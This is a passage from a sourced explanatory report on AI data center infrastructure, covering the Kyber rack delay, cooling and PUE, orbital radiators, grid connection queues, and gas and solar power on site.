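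Kyber replaces the cables with a large circuit board, or midplane, in the middle of the rack. Computing trays plug into one side and switch trays into the other, and the board carries all the data between them. On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that this board was still too hard to manufacture and that Kyber had been delayed to 2028. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the board has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, and copper lines at most 25 micrometres wide. Connecting 144 GPUs without the board would take more than 20,000 cables.

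Nvidia's alternatives have also run into trouble. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* says the company dropped a plan to join two current-generation racks back to back after cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the work of running it. A larger system, which would link eight racks with optical cables, is probably also late or limited to small volumes.

Nvidia denied the delay and said its product roadmap hadn't changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) quotes the company as saying "our roadmap is intact," which doesn't include a date for Kyber. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of the current Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber rumours. SemiAnalysis's account is more convincing because it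 named a specific part and problem, but neither side has published anything that would settle the matter.

The dates for 800 volts are uncertain for similar reasons. Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, reports that Nvidia demonstrated the system in its laboratory in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, expects production to begin in early 2027, but cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that large-scale use of racks that run directly on 800 volts could slip beyond 2028. Both dates can be right, because the first-stage power racks can ship before any computer accepts 800 volts. Delta Electronics, a large maker of power supplies, has begun shipping high-voltage DC equipment and expects larger volumes in 2027, according to Tu (2026), in *Delta's move into HVDC signals a shift in AI data-center power*.

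Kyber may also need less power than Nvidia first announced, because the company has reportedly cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra. SemiAnalysis says the remaining version has two dies and about half the performance. If the power per two-die package, including a share of the rack's other equipment, matched that of a Rubin GPU at its highest power setting, 144 packages would draw about 450 kilowatts.

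The part that carries data between closely packed chips is holding up Kyber. Neither heat nor the power supply seems to have caused the delay. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia will make up for the missing racks by selling many more of its present design. Two Rubin racks hold the same 144 GPUs as one Kyber rack and take up an extra half square metre of floor. Customers lose the fast copper links between the two groups of 72 GPUs, which matters for models that need more than 72 GPUs to work as one machine.

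## Getting heat out of the building

Liquid loops carry heat only as far as the building's own water system. A site that draws a gigawatt has to release about a gigawatt of heat outdoors in every season, and the equipment that does this uses electricity that could otherwise power chips.

### Dry coolers, towers and chillers

A dry cooler is a large radiator. Warm water from the building flows through finned tubes while fans blow outdoor air across them. The cooler consumes no water and needs electricity only for fans and pumps, but it can't cool the water below the temperature of the outdoor air. If the air warms by 10°C, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 83,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 3 metres a second, that airflow would need 28,000 square metres of coils, an area less than 1 percent of the land at Abilene.

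A cooling tower evaporates some of its water to cool the rest. Each litre absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours as it evaporates, so a tower that sheds all its heat this way uses about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. The tower cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature air can reach by evaporating water into it. Towers work well in desert air at 40°C and 15 percent humidity, where the wet-bulb temperature is about 21°C. More humid air, at 35°C and 60 percent humidity, has a wet-bulb temperature of about 28°C.

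A chiller is a refrigerator for water. Its compressor moves heat from cold water to something hotter than the outdoor air, so it works in any weather, but it uses far more electricity. The minimum is

work / heat removed = (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

with both temperatures in kelvins. To make 20°C water on an afternoon when the hot side has to reach 50°C, the compressor needs at least 30/293, or 10 percent of the heat it removes. Real machines need around twice the minimum. On a mild day, with the hot side at 35°C, the minimum falls to 5 percent.

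The chiller then sheds its heat through either dry coils or a cooling tower. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024), chillers with dry coils generally use more electricity than those with towers, but they use no water. Many sites bypass their chillers when the weather is cool enough. Others add "adiabatic assistance" to dry coolers, which wets the incoming air only on hot days.

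### What 45°C coolant changes

A building that needs 20°C water must run chillers or cooling towers through any warm summer. If the chips accept coolant at 45°C, dry coolers alone are enough in much hotter weather. Each heat exchanger between the chips and the outdoor air needs a temperature difference of several degrees, so the practical limit on outdoor temperature is below 45°C. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers through Cooling, Energy Storage, and Computing Adaptation*, assume that dry coolers are enough up to 35°C outdoors, and say that many real systems need additional cooling at lower temperatures.

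Nvidia claims this design can cut water use from about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year with conventional towers to nearly zero. It also claims that a 50-megawatt site can save over $4 million a year in energy and water by moving to liquid cooling. Nvidia's director of data center cooling told Parker that some climates might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year."

The water baseline of 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour is believable for a site with cooling towers. It is somewhat below the 1.5 litres for evaporation alone, as expected if the site doesn't run at full load all year. But it is about three times the US average, which Shehabi and colleagues put at 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in 2023. If the $4 million saving were all electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would equal 13 percent of what a 50-megawatt load uses in a year. An old, inefficient site could save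 that much, but a good modern one spends less than that on cooling in total.

The independent checks rely on models rather than measurements. Shehabi and colleagues simulated liquid-cooled AI data centers with water at up to 45°C, using weather from 965 US stations, and found that dry coolers could handle the heat for much of the year in favourable climates. But they expected average water use to rise to 0.45–0.48 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2028, partly because of liquid cooling. Their base case for liquid-cooled sites uses cooling towers, which evaporate water but save electricity. An owner who is short of power may prefer towers even where warm coolant makes it possible to avoid evaporating water.

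A site that runs chillers for only 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours, saves nearly all the energy they would use running year-round. But it still has to buy the chillers, and during those hours it must either have enough power for them or slow its computers down.

### Average and peak PUE

Operators have measured PUE since 2007, when the average was 2.50. It was 1.65 in 2014 and 1.52 in 2026, according to *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). Most of the improvement came in the first seven years, when operators sealed off hot aisles, let rooms run warmer and installed better fans. Since then, the average has improved mainly because new buildings opened, while old ones stayed in use. More than a quarter of the survey's respondents work in data centers over 15 years old.

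As with the Uptime Institute's rack densities, these averages count every facility equally. Other measures give lower figures:

| What the average covers | Annual PUE |
|---|---|
| Surveyed facilities worldwide, 2026 | 1.52 |
| The same survey, weighted by capacity | 1.36 |
| All US data centers, 2024 (model) | 1.45 |
| US facilities serving AI equipment, 2024 (model) | 1.145 |
| Google's large data centers, 2025 | 1.09 |

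The capacity-weighted figure comes from Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and the two US figures come from the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Smith and colleagues expect the national average to reach 1.36 by 2030 but the AI figure to fall only to 1.136. Models like theirs assume equipment works as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues say is rarely true. PUE also counts the fans inside servers as IT power, so removing them saves electricity but slightly raises the ratio.

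A developer can't use these numbers to work out how many chips a grid connection can support, because they are all annual averages. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives quarterly figures for each campus. In 2025 the PUE of its air-cooled site in Storey County, Nevada, rose from 1.09 in the first quarter to 1.22 in the third. At Henderson, in a much hotter part of the state, it rose only from 1.07 to 1.12 because that site cools by evaporating water. Even a quarterly figure averages hot afternoons with cool nights, so it understates the peak. In a response to a European Union consultation, which Ren and colleagues cite, Google put the peak PUE of a highly optimised dry system in Central Europe at 1.35, compared with 1.10 with evaporative cooling.

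A site that lowers its PUE at full load from 1.4 to 1.1 can support 1.4/1.1 = 1.27 times as much IT power on the same connection. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that gain equals about three months of growth, and the site can make it only once. An AI site already at 1.145 would gain at most 14.5 percent from perfect cooling and lossless wiring, which is less than two months of growth. Still, 27 percent more computers would be very valuable to a company with a fixed power supply.

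### The summer problem

A site with a 100-megawatt connection might have a PUE of 1.05 in winter and 1.35 on the hottest afternoon. If the owner sizes the site for that afternoon, it can hold 74 megawatts of computers. In winter the site then draws only 78 megawatts, leaving 22 megawatts unused. If the owner instead installs 95 megawatts of computers, enough to use the full connection in winter, 22 percent of that load has to stop on the hottest afternoon.

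Designers usually size a data center's power supply for hot weather. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) multiply the maximum IT load by the PUE that a site exceeds in only 1 percent of hours, then add 5 percent. They get 131 megawatts for 100,000 H100s whose servers need at most 106 megawatts, which implies a PUE of about 1.17 in those hot hours.

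Ren and colleagues propose a way to use more of the power connection, which they call ComputeAmp. In each period of 15 minutes or an hour, a controller can evaporate water to help the dry coolers, discharge batteries, or slow and postpone computing. It chooses the combination with the lowest total penalty that keeps the site within its power limit. The penalty has a weight for each litre of water, each unit of energy through the battery and each reduction in computing, and the weights can change over time. During a drought, the operator can set the weight on water so high that the controller stops using it. A landlord who rents space to other companies and can't slow their servers can set the weight on computing reductions high enough to rule them out.

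Batteries alone can't easily cover the extra power needed for cooling because hot spells last too long. In simulations for Virginia and Texas that Ren and colleagues reproduce, a very efficient site's annual PUE is below 1.05, but its PUE often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours, and high-PUE periods can last 5 to 12 hours a day for months. With 95 megawatts of computers and a PUE of 1.18, the site in the example would exceed its power limit by about 12 megawatts. Covering that excess for eight hours would take about 100 megawatt-hours, four times what a typical backup battery for such a site holds, and the battery would have to recharge every night.

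Ren and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of a data center in Austin, Texas, from July to September 2023, a summer when the city reached 100°F (38°C) 45 days in a row. The computers drew 84.5 megawatts on average and 98.6 at most. Above 35°C, the site could either run refrigeration, at a PUE of 1.18, or wet the incoming air. They tried connections of 100, 105 and 110 megawatts and batteries of 25 and 200 megawatt-hours. They left out computing adjustments, so the simulation covers only two of the three methods.

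With a tight grid connection, the site needed more water, deeper battery discharge, or both. At peak load and a PUE of 1.18, it needs 116 megawatts, more than any of the three connections can supply. Water cooling cuts that to at most about 103.5 megawatts, which is within the 105-megawatt connection's limit but above that of the smallest, at 100 megawatts, where the site also needs the battery. Without water cooling, a small battery could run out. A bigger water tank, filled when demand was low, greatly reduced the site's peak draw on the city's water supply.

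Ren and colleagues call these results "a directional illustration", and the cooling model is idealised. It counts only the minimum water, and its PUE of 1.18 for refrigeration is optimistic compared with Google's 1.35. By the model's figures, lowering PUE from 1.18 to 1.05 in the hottest hours makes room for 12 percent more computers, or about six weeks of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

They also estimate that using evaporative assistance instead of dry cooling alone at every US data center built after 2023 could free 10–30 GW for computing by 2030. The estimate assumes a high-growth scenario and a 10–30 percent reduction in peak PUE. They equate this power to 15–45 million H100s, or 667 watts each, which is less than the chip's own TDP. Counting the rest of the server, the same power would support about 8–24 million H100s.

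### Water, heat waves and equipment

Evaporating water to save power works only where there is water to spare. At Nvidia's baseline for cooling towers, a gigawatt site would use 2.6 billion gallons a year. Google replenished about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78 percent of its freshwater consumption, according to its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. The whole company therefore consumed about 9.9 billion gallons of freshwater, and one such site would add about a quarter to that. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's water and electricity use both reached records in 2025, although its data centers became more efficient.

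Data center companies' water use is difficult to compare. The usual measure is water usage effectiveness, the litres a site uses on its premises for each kilowatt-hour of computing. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, available on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, analyzed the top twenty data center companies and found that seven publish no figure. Some of the others report the water they withdraw, some report only the part they lose, and almost none separate recycled wastewater from drinking water. Amazon's cloud division, which paid for the research, had the lowest figure. The analysts say they kept full editorial independence.

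Local opposition has already changed the cooling plans for some data centers. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly revoked Google's permit for a data center in Santiago over its effect on the local aquifer, and the company said it would start again with an air-cooled design. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer kept the site and switched to a design that needs almost no cooling water. Google has also chosen air cooling for a new campus in Wilbarger County, Texas, where it says it will use water only for purposes such as kitchens.

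These companies could still build, but they saved water by using more electricity, which is also scarce. If dry cooling raises a site's peak PUE from 1.10 to 1.35, as in Google's European example, the same grid connection supports 19 percent fewer computers. The developer can compensate with a larger connection if the local utility can provide one.

Heat waves can also overwhelm a cooling plant that was adequate when it was built. On July 19, 2022, when London reached 40°C for the first time on record, cooling failed at Google and Oracle data centers there, and both companies shut down equipment. Designers can allow for hotter weather with bigger coils or spare chillers, but these cost more and may sit idle for most of the year. Donnellan and colleagues expect construction to speed up in deserts and the subtropics, where mechanical cooling is hardest to avoid, so the problem will probably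 grow.

Donnellan and colleagues also report long lead times for equipment, and the share of operators whose managers are very concerned about supply chains rose by eight percentage points in a year. A late chiller delays one building, but chiller delays would slow the whole industry's growth only if factories couldn't expand as fast as orders. Where coolant at 45°C lets a site rely on dry coolers, the site needs fewer chillers or none.

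### Radiating heat in orbit

Several companies want to avoid local limits by putting data centers in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025, according to *AsterMind V1* (2026). Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026, and plans a year of experiments, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (2026). *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists much larger proposals, including US regulatory filings by SpaceX for one million satellites and by Blue Origin for 51,600. SpaceX's first design, AI1, is a 150-kilowatt satellite, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). That is about the power of one GB200 rack, and a gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites.

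Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A flat panel with two exposed faces sheds

q = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴

watts per square metre. Here ε is the emissivity (1 for a perfect radiator), σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 45°C (318 K) and an emissivity of 0.9, q is about 1,040 watts. A gigawatt therefore needs about 1 square kilometre of panel, before counting absorbed sunlight. If one face pointed at the Sun and absorbed 20 percent of the light, it would take in about 270 watts per square metre, a quarter of what the panel sheds. Designers avoid most of this by turning the panels edge-on to the Sun.

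The solar panels would be larger than the square-kilometre radiator. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so cells with 30 percent efficiency would need about 2.4 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt.

Practical designs shed much less heat per square metre than the ideal radiator. The consultancy BCG estimates that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs roughly 400 square metres of radiator, and thinks lighter radiators and boiling coolant could cut that by 30 percent and then by another 40 percent. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a computing node that sheds 2 kilowatts from a 2-by-3-metre panel while its electronics run at 80°C.

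| Radiator | Heat shed per m² of panel | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, at 45°C | 1,040 W | 1 km² |
| BCG, present technology | 250 W | 4 km² |
| BCG, with both improvements | about 600 W | 1.7 km² |
| Tether design | about 330 W | 3 km² |

Whether radiators this large are affordable depends mostly on their weight. The tether design's radiator weighs about 5 kilograms, so a gigawatt would need 2,500 tonnes of radiators. Launching them at today's price of roughly $1,500 a kilogram would cost $3.75 billion, a tenth of the price of a gigawatt of IT power on Earth. But the design is preliminary, and its radiator weighs less than a kilogram per square metre, compared with about 14 kilograms for the International Space Station's main radiators. Launching three square kilometres of radiators at that weight would cost $63 billion.

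This helps explain why informed people disagree about cooling in orbit. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, call it "surprisingly manageable" and possibly cheaper than on Earth. Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, thinks it may be the industry's biggest obstacle. The radiation formula supports Parrack and Moorhouse's view, since it doesn't rule out cooling in orbit, but Pan's worry is more reasonable as a point about engineering. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats heat as a problem of geometry, mass and reliability, including leaks when debris punctures a radiator. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) adds that solar arrays and antennas can block a radiator's view of space, and that software may have to schedule work around temperature changes during each orbit.

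The simplest way to shrink the radiators is to run them hotter. The heat radiated per square metre rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so raising the radiators from 350 to 385 K cuts the area needed by almost a third, provided the chips can tolerate it. BCG notes that SpaceX has shown a 110-square-metre radiator. If it is meant for the 150-kilowatt AI1 and both faces radiate freely, its surface would have to average at least 67°C.

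*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a more radical design that puts the chips between the solar cells and a radiator on the back. This removes the separate radiator and much of the wiring. The heat is also easy to calculate, because the chips give off only energy that the panel has absorbed as sunlight. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the light and radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 settles at about 58°C, whether or not its chips are running.

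However, the chips would be very far apart, because a single 2,300-watt Rubin GPU would need almost 6 square metres of panel at 30 percent efficiency. Large training runs need fast links between chips, and Parrack and Moorhouse expect limited bandwidth between satellites to confine orbital data centers to inference at first. They also estimate that owners would need about 38 percent more supporting hardware over five years because nobody can replace failed chips. By their estimate, orbit would reach cost parity with off-grid power on Earth if launch prices fell to about $250 a kilogram, a sixth of today's. They don't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of AI compute before 2030.

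## Getting electricity to the site

A data center on the ground needs either a grid connection or its own power plant. Getting the grid connection often takes longer than building the data center. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that developers will pay to get around these waits and will be delayed by only months. Other analysts expect delays of years, at least for developers who rely on the grid.

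### From a request to live servers

A developer who wants grid power starts by asking the utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers add the new site to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They estimate what the upgrades would cost, and the developer decides whether to continue. If the developer goes ahead, the engineers design the physical connection and quote a price for it. The utility waits until both sides sign an agreement before it starts building the lines and the substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the site. The grid also needs enough power plants to supply the new load, and new plants go through a similar process in a separate queue.

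Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that grid connection agreements signed in 2023 came a median of 34 months after the request. By that year the median power plant waited 55 months for its connection, up from under 20 in 2005. Part of the delay comes from developers withdrawing their requests, as they have done with 72 percent of those made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of projects later in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened.

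Those figures are for power plants. For data centers, Newkirk and colleagues assume waits of 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state, using Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's records of power plant queues as a stand-in. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* mentions waits of more than eight years in parts of PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey. If the site needs a new transmission line, the line can take a decade, according to Quartz (2026).

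Equipment is also slow to arrive. The SemiAnalysis report *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid at three to four years. The historical norm was about 18 months.

| Item | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, by state | 2.5–5 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
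| Grid connection, Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| New transmission line | about 10 years | Quartz |
| Power plant transformer | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine, quoted waitlists | 4–7 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Large, efficient gas plant, from planning to operation | 4–6 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
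| Small gas turbine plant, from order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |

The equipment times come from market analysts and manufacturers' quotes, not official statistics, and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts built on its own figures. The times overlap, so adding them up would overstate the wait. For example, Newkirk and colleagues allow 36 months for a turbine to arrive and 40 months to build a simple gas plant, but assume that only 30 percent of the construction has to wait for the turbine. The total is 36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months, compared with 76 if the two times were simply added.

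### Queues full of speculative projects

Grid connection queues overstate real demand. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of large loads, although its record demand is about 85 GW. Data centers made up over 87 percent of the requested load. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classes 311 GW as phantom demand from data centers that are unlikely to be built. That would leave around 46 GW of serious data center requests, more than half of ERCOT's record demand.

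Speculative requests pile up because they cost little to file. Texas now requires developers to prove they control the land, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and agree to cut power use in emergencies, and speculative filings have slowed. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has also begun to study projects in batches. The first batch includes about 300 data centers of 75 megawatts or more. Walton (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to audit the proposals by December 10, 2026, before connections of large loads could resume.

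Federal regulators are trying to speed up grid connections elsewhere. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six grid operators to change or defend their rules for large loads. A national rule would have taken longer and almost certainly ended up in court, according to Latitude Media. PJM responded on November 16 by proposing to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be a large improvement on the present studies, but developers would still have to wait for the construction that follows.

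### The case that power will hold AI back

A fast connection doesn't help if the grid has no spare power. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available at times of peak demand. In its auction for 2027–28, it could buy only enough capacity for a reserve of 14.4 percent, about 6.5 GW short of its 20 percent target. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US as a whole will run out of spare reliable capacity in 2027. They expect the country to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027. Companies are building far more solar and battery capacity than that, but grid planners count little of it as reliable, because solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening and batteries run down after a few hours.

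Since 2020, developers in PJM have cancelled about 24 GW of power plants that already had signed agreements, mostly because of late equipment or problems with permits or financing.

CSIS says the largest cloud companies already lack the electricity to run the chips they own. The newsletter writer ruima quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying it was now more accurate to call the company short of power than short of GPUs. He was talking about powered buildings as well as electricity, so his remark doesn't show that the grid alone is the cause.

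Local opposition adds further delay. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause data center construction, and at least four Indiana counties had passed moratoria. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it. Knuhtsen and colleagues listed no project past an early stage in any of these places, and all of Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned. So far, moratoria have mostly passed where little was being built, and a ban in Texas or Virginia would be far more serious.

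Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico planned for Oracle, is a better example of how opposition can affect a well-funded project. In November 2025 its developers applied to build two separate gas plants on the site. Each would have stayed just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a long federal review. One could have emitted 521 tons at full output, and the developers asked for a legal cap of 248.9 tons. State officials replied that they couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. After about 7,155 public comments, the developers withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

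The gas supply then fell behind schedule. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the contractual date for first gas, August 15, 2026, passed without an approved route. A week later, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air permit proceeding. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues had expected first power in 2029. By September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expected gas in spring 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so even specialists who follow the filings closely can revise a forecast by more than a year within three months.

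### The case that developers will pay their way out

Epoch AI says that chips cost about ten times as much as electricity in the largest AI data centers. If the price of power tripled, the combined cost would rise by only about 18 percent. Epoch AI argues that companies willing to buy the chips should therefore be willing to pay for unusual or inefficient ways of getting electricity sooner. It expects power problems to add "months — but not years" to building times.

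It also disputes the common belief that America has forgotten how to build power plants. US generation has been flat for decades, but so have demand and inflation-adjusted prices. If supply had been unable to keep up with demand, prices should have risen.

Epoch AI points to gas turbine makers for future supply. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens plans 22 GW a year, rising to over 30. Together they would produce more than 200 GW by 2030. But they sell worldwide, and US customers provide only about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens'. If those shares also applied to turbines, the US would get about 70 GW. Grid planners would count on roughly 80 percent of that at peak times, or under 60 GW, and other customers want some of it. Epoch AI acknowledges these limits but argues that AI companies could outbid other buyers.

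The analysts who worry most about power largely agree about the cost of electricity. They disagree mainly about whether paying more gets developers power sooner. CSIS says developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price. But paying more often doesn't speed up a grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later delay it to 2029, facing little or no penalty, even when the customer has put up very large financial guarantees.

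Money is more useful for getting equipment sooner. Some buyers now sell their places in the turbine queue. Holbrook and colleagues cite one sale at 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included, for delivery years sooner than a new order. These sales change who gets a turbine but don't increase the total supply. However, high prices have also brought in new suppliers. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Caterpillar is raising its output of large gas engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO expects its annual output to grow from 3.5 GW to about 10 GW between 2025 and 2030.

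This evidence supports Epoch AI's view for companies that can generate their own power, but companies that depend on the grid already commonly face delays of several years.

### The value of a year

Newkirk and colleagues (November 2026) put a price on waiting. Their model designs a power supply for a data center with 100,000 H100s at each of 4,317 locations in the continental US. It compares a grid connection with three off-grid options: a gas plant with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries wired for either AC or DC. Each off-grid design has to meet the site's full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. For every option, the model works out

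speed-adjusted cost = (building + running + lost computing) / energy delivered

with all future amounts discounted at 7 percent a year. Lost computing is the number of GPUs times the hours they wait times $2.40, the market rent for an H100. For 100,000 GPUs, that comes to $2.1 billion a year.

If the model ignores the computing lost while waiting for power, the grid is cheapest almost everywhere. In the oil country of West Texas, off-grid solar with DC wiring costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of industrial grid power in the state. With AC wiring it costs 33 cents, mainly because AC needs inverters and wastes more energy. Once the model includes lost computing, DC solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations, because it takes two years to build, compared with four for gas and up to five for the grid. If gas plants took only three years, solar would be cheapest in 55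 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

Speed matters so much because, by a rough calculation, the rent lost in a year's delay would cover an extra 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for nearly 12 years. A site of this size uses around 0.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the higher price would add about $180 million to its annual bill. Even if GPU rents fell a good deal, solar would still beat the grid at the median location as long as an H100 rented for more than $1.61 an hour.

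The finding that speed matters more than energy cost is more convincing than the result in favour of solar. The model's gas plants use only turbines, which have long waiting lists, and leave out the engines and fuel cells that data center companies are now ordering. The model also assumes that developers can get the land without delay, and some of the DC equipment isn't yet on the market. However, it also favours the grid by not charging the data center for grid upgrades.

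Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant for a site with one gigawatt of IT power would cost about $5 billion. That is most of the extra cost of going off-grid, because the fuel costs about as much as grid power. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, a simple gas plant uses about 5.8 cents' worth of gas per kilowatt-hour if gas costs $5 per million Btu, and they assume grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents.

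What the developer gains depends on what would happen to the chips in the meantime:

- **The chips are already paid for and would sit idle.** SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud company earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Almost all of that would be lost, so the power plant pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by five or six months.
- **The developer would put off buying the chips.** It then also puts off paying for them. At Epoch AI's prices, $26 billion of servers and networks written off over five years, $12 billion of construction over 15 years and 8 percent interest on the total come to about $9 billion a year. The lost profit is only about $2 billion, and the plant has to save two and a half years to pay for itself.

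Newkirk and colleagues use the full rental price, which fits the first case. A developer in the second case would also get newer chips by waiting. AI labs have a stronger reason to hurry than cloud companies. Holbrook and colleagues say that selling access to a leading model can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. That figure is for today's market, and a lab might not be able to sell the output of many more gigawatts at the same price.

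### Gas on site

xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center in Memphis online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts at first, so the company brought in gas turbines and eventually had 422 megawatts of them. It planned to keep them as backup once the grid connection was ready.

University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's Memphis site after the turbines arrived. The turbines reportedly had no pollution controls. For Colossus 2, its next Memphis site, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where officials let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court.

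Pollution limits make the 122-day record hard to repeat at a larger scale. Even with good controls, a gas plant might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 250 MW plant running all year would emit 241 tons, just under the threshold for the long federal review. A 1 GW plant would emit about 970 tons, so its developer would have to go through the review, use a cleaner source such as fuel cells, or find a state with a faster route.

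Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They expect only about 3 GW of computing to be running on such power by the end of the year, so nearly all of this equipment is still unproven. The turbine queue is full through 2030, so many buyers have turned to engines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each for 1.4 GW of IT power. Together they can generate over 2.1 GW, about 50 percent more than the computers need. The extra capacity powers cooling and makes up for engines that are out of service.

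Off-grid plants also have to handle sudden changes in demand without the thousands of heavy spinning generators that help absorb them on the grid. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10–20 megawatts several times a second, and the company added 150 megawatts of batteries. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft. Low demand is also a problem, because many modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half power.

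### Solar with batteries

Solar panels require no air permit, pipeline or wait for turbines, but they need a lot of land. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometres and can power about 0.2 GW of data centers. A 1 GW site would therefore need around 150 square kilometres of panels, more than 40 times the area of the Abilene campus.

The cost of off-grid solar power depends more on the weather than on total sunshine, because a site needs enough panels and batteries to get through its longest cloudy spell. Newkirk and colleagues compare two places that get about the same sunlight over a year. Solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in dry western Colorado and 61 cents in a foggy part of northern California. They also find that raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent is worth the cost nearly everywhere, but raising it to 99.9 percent is not.

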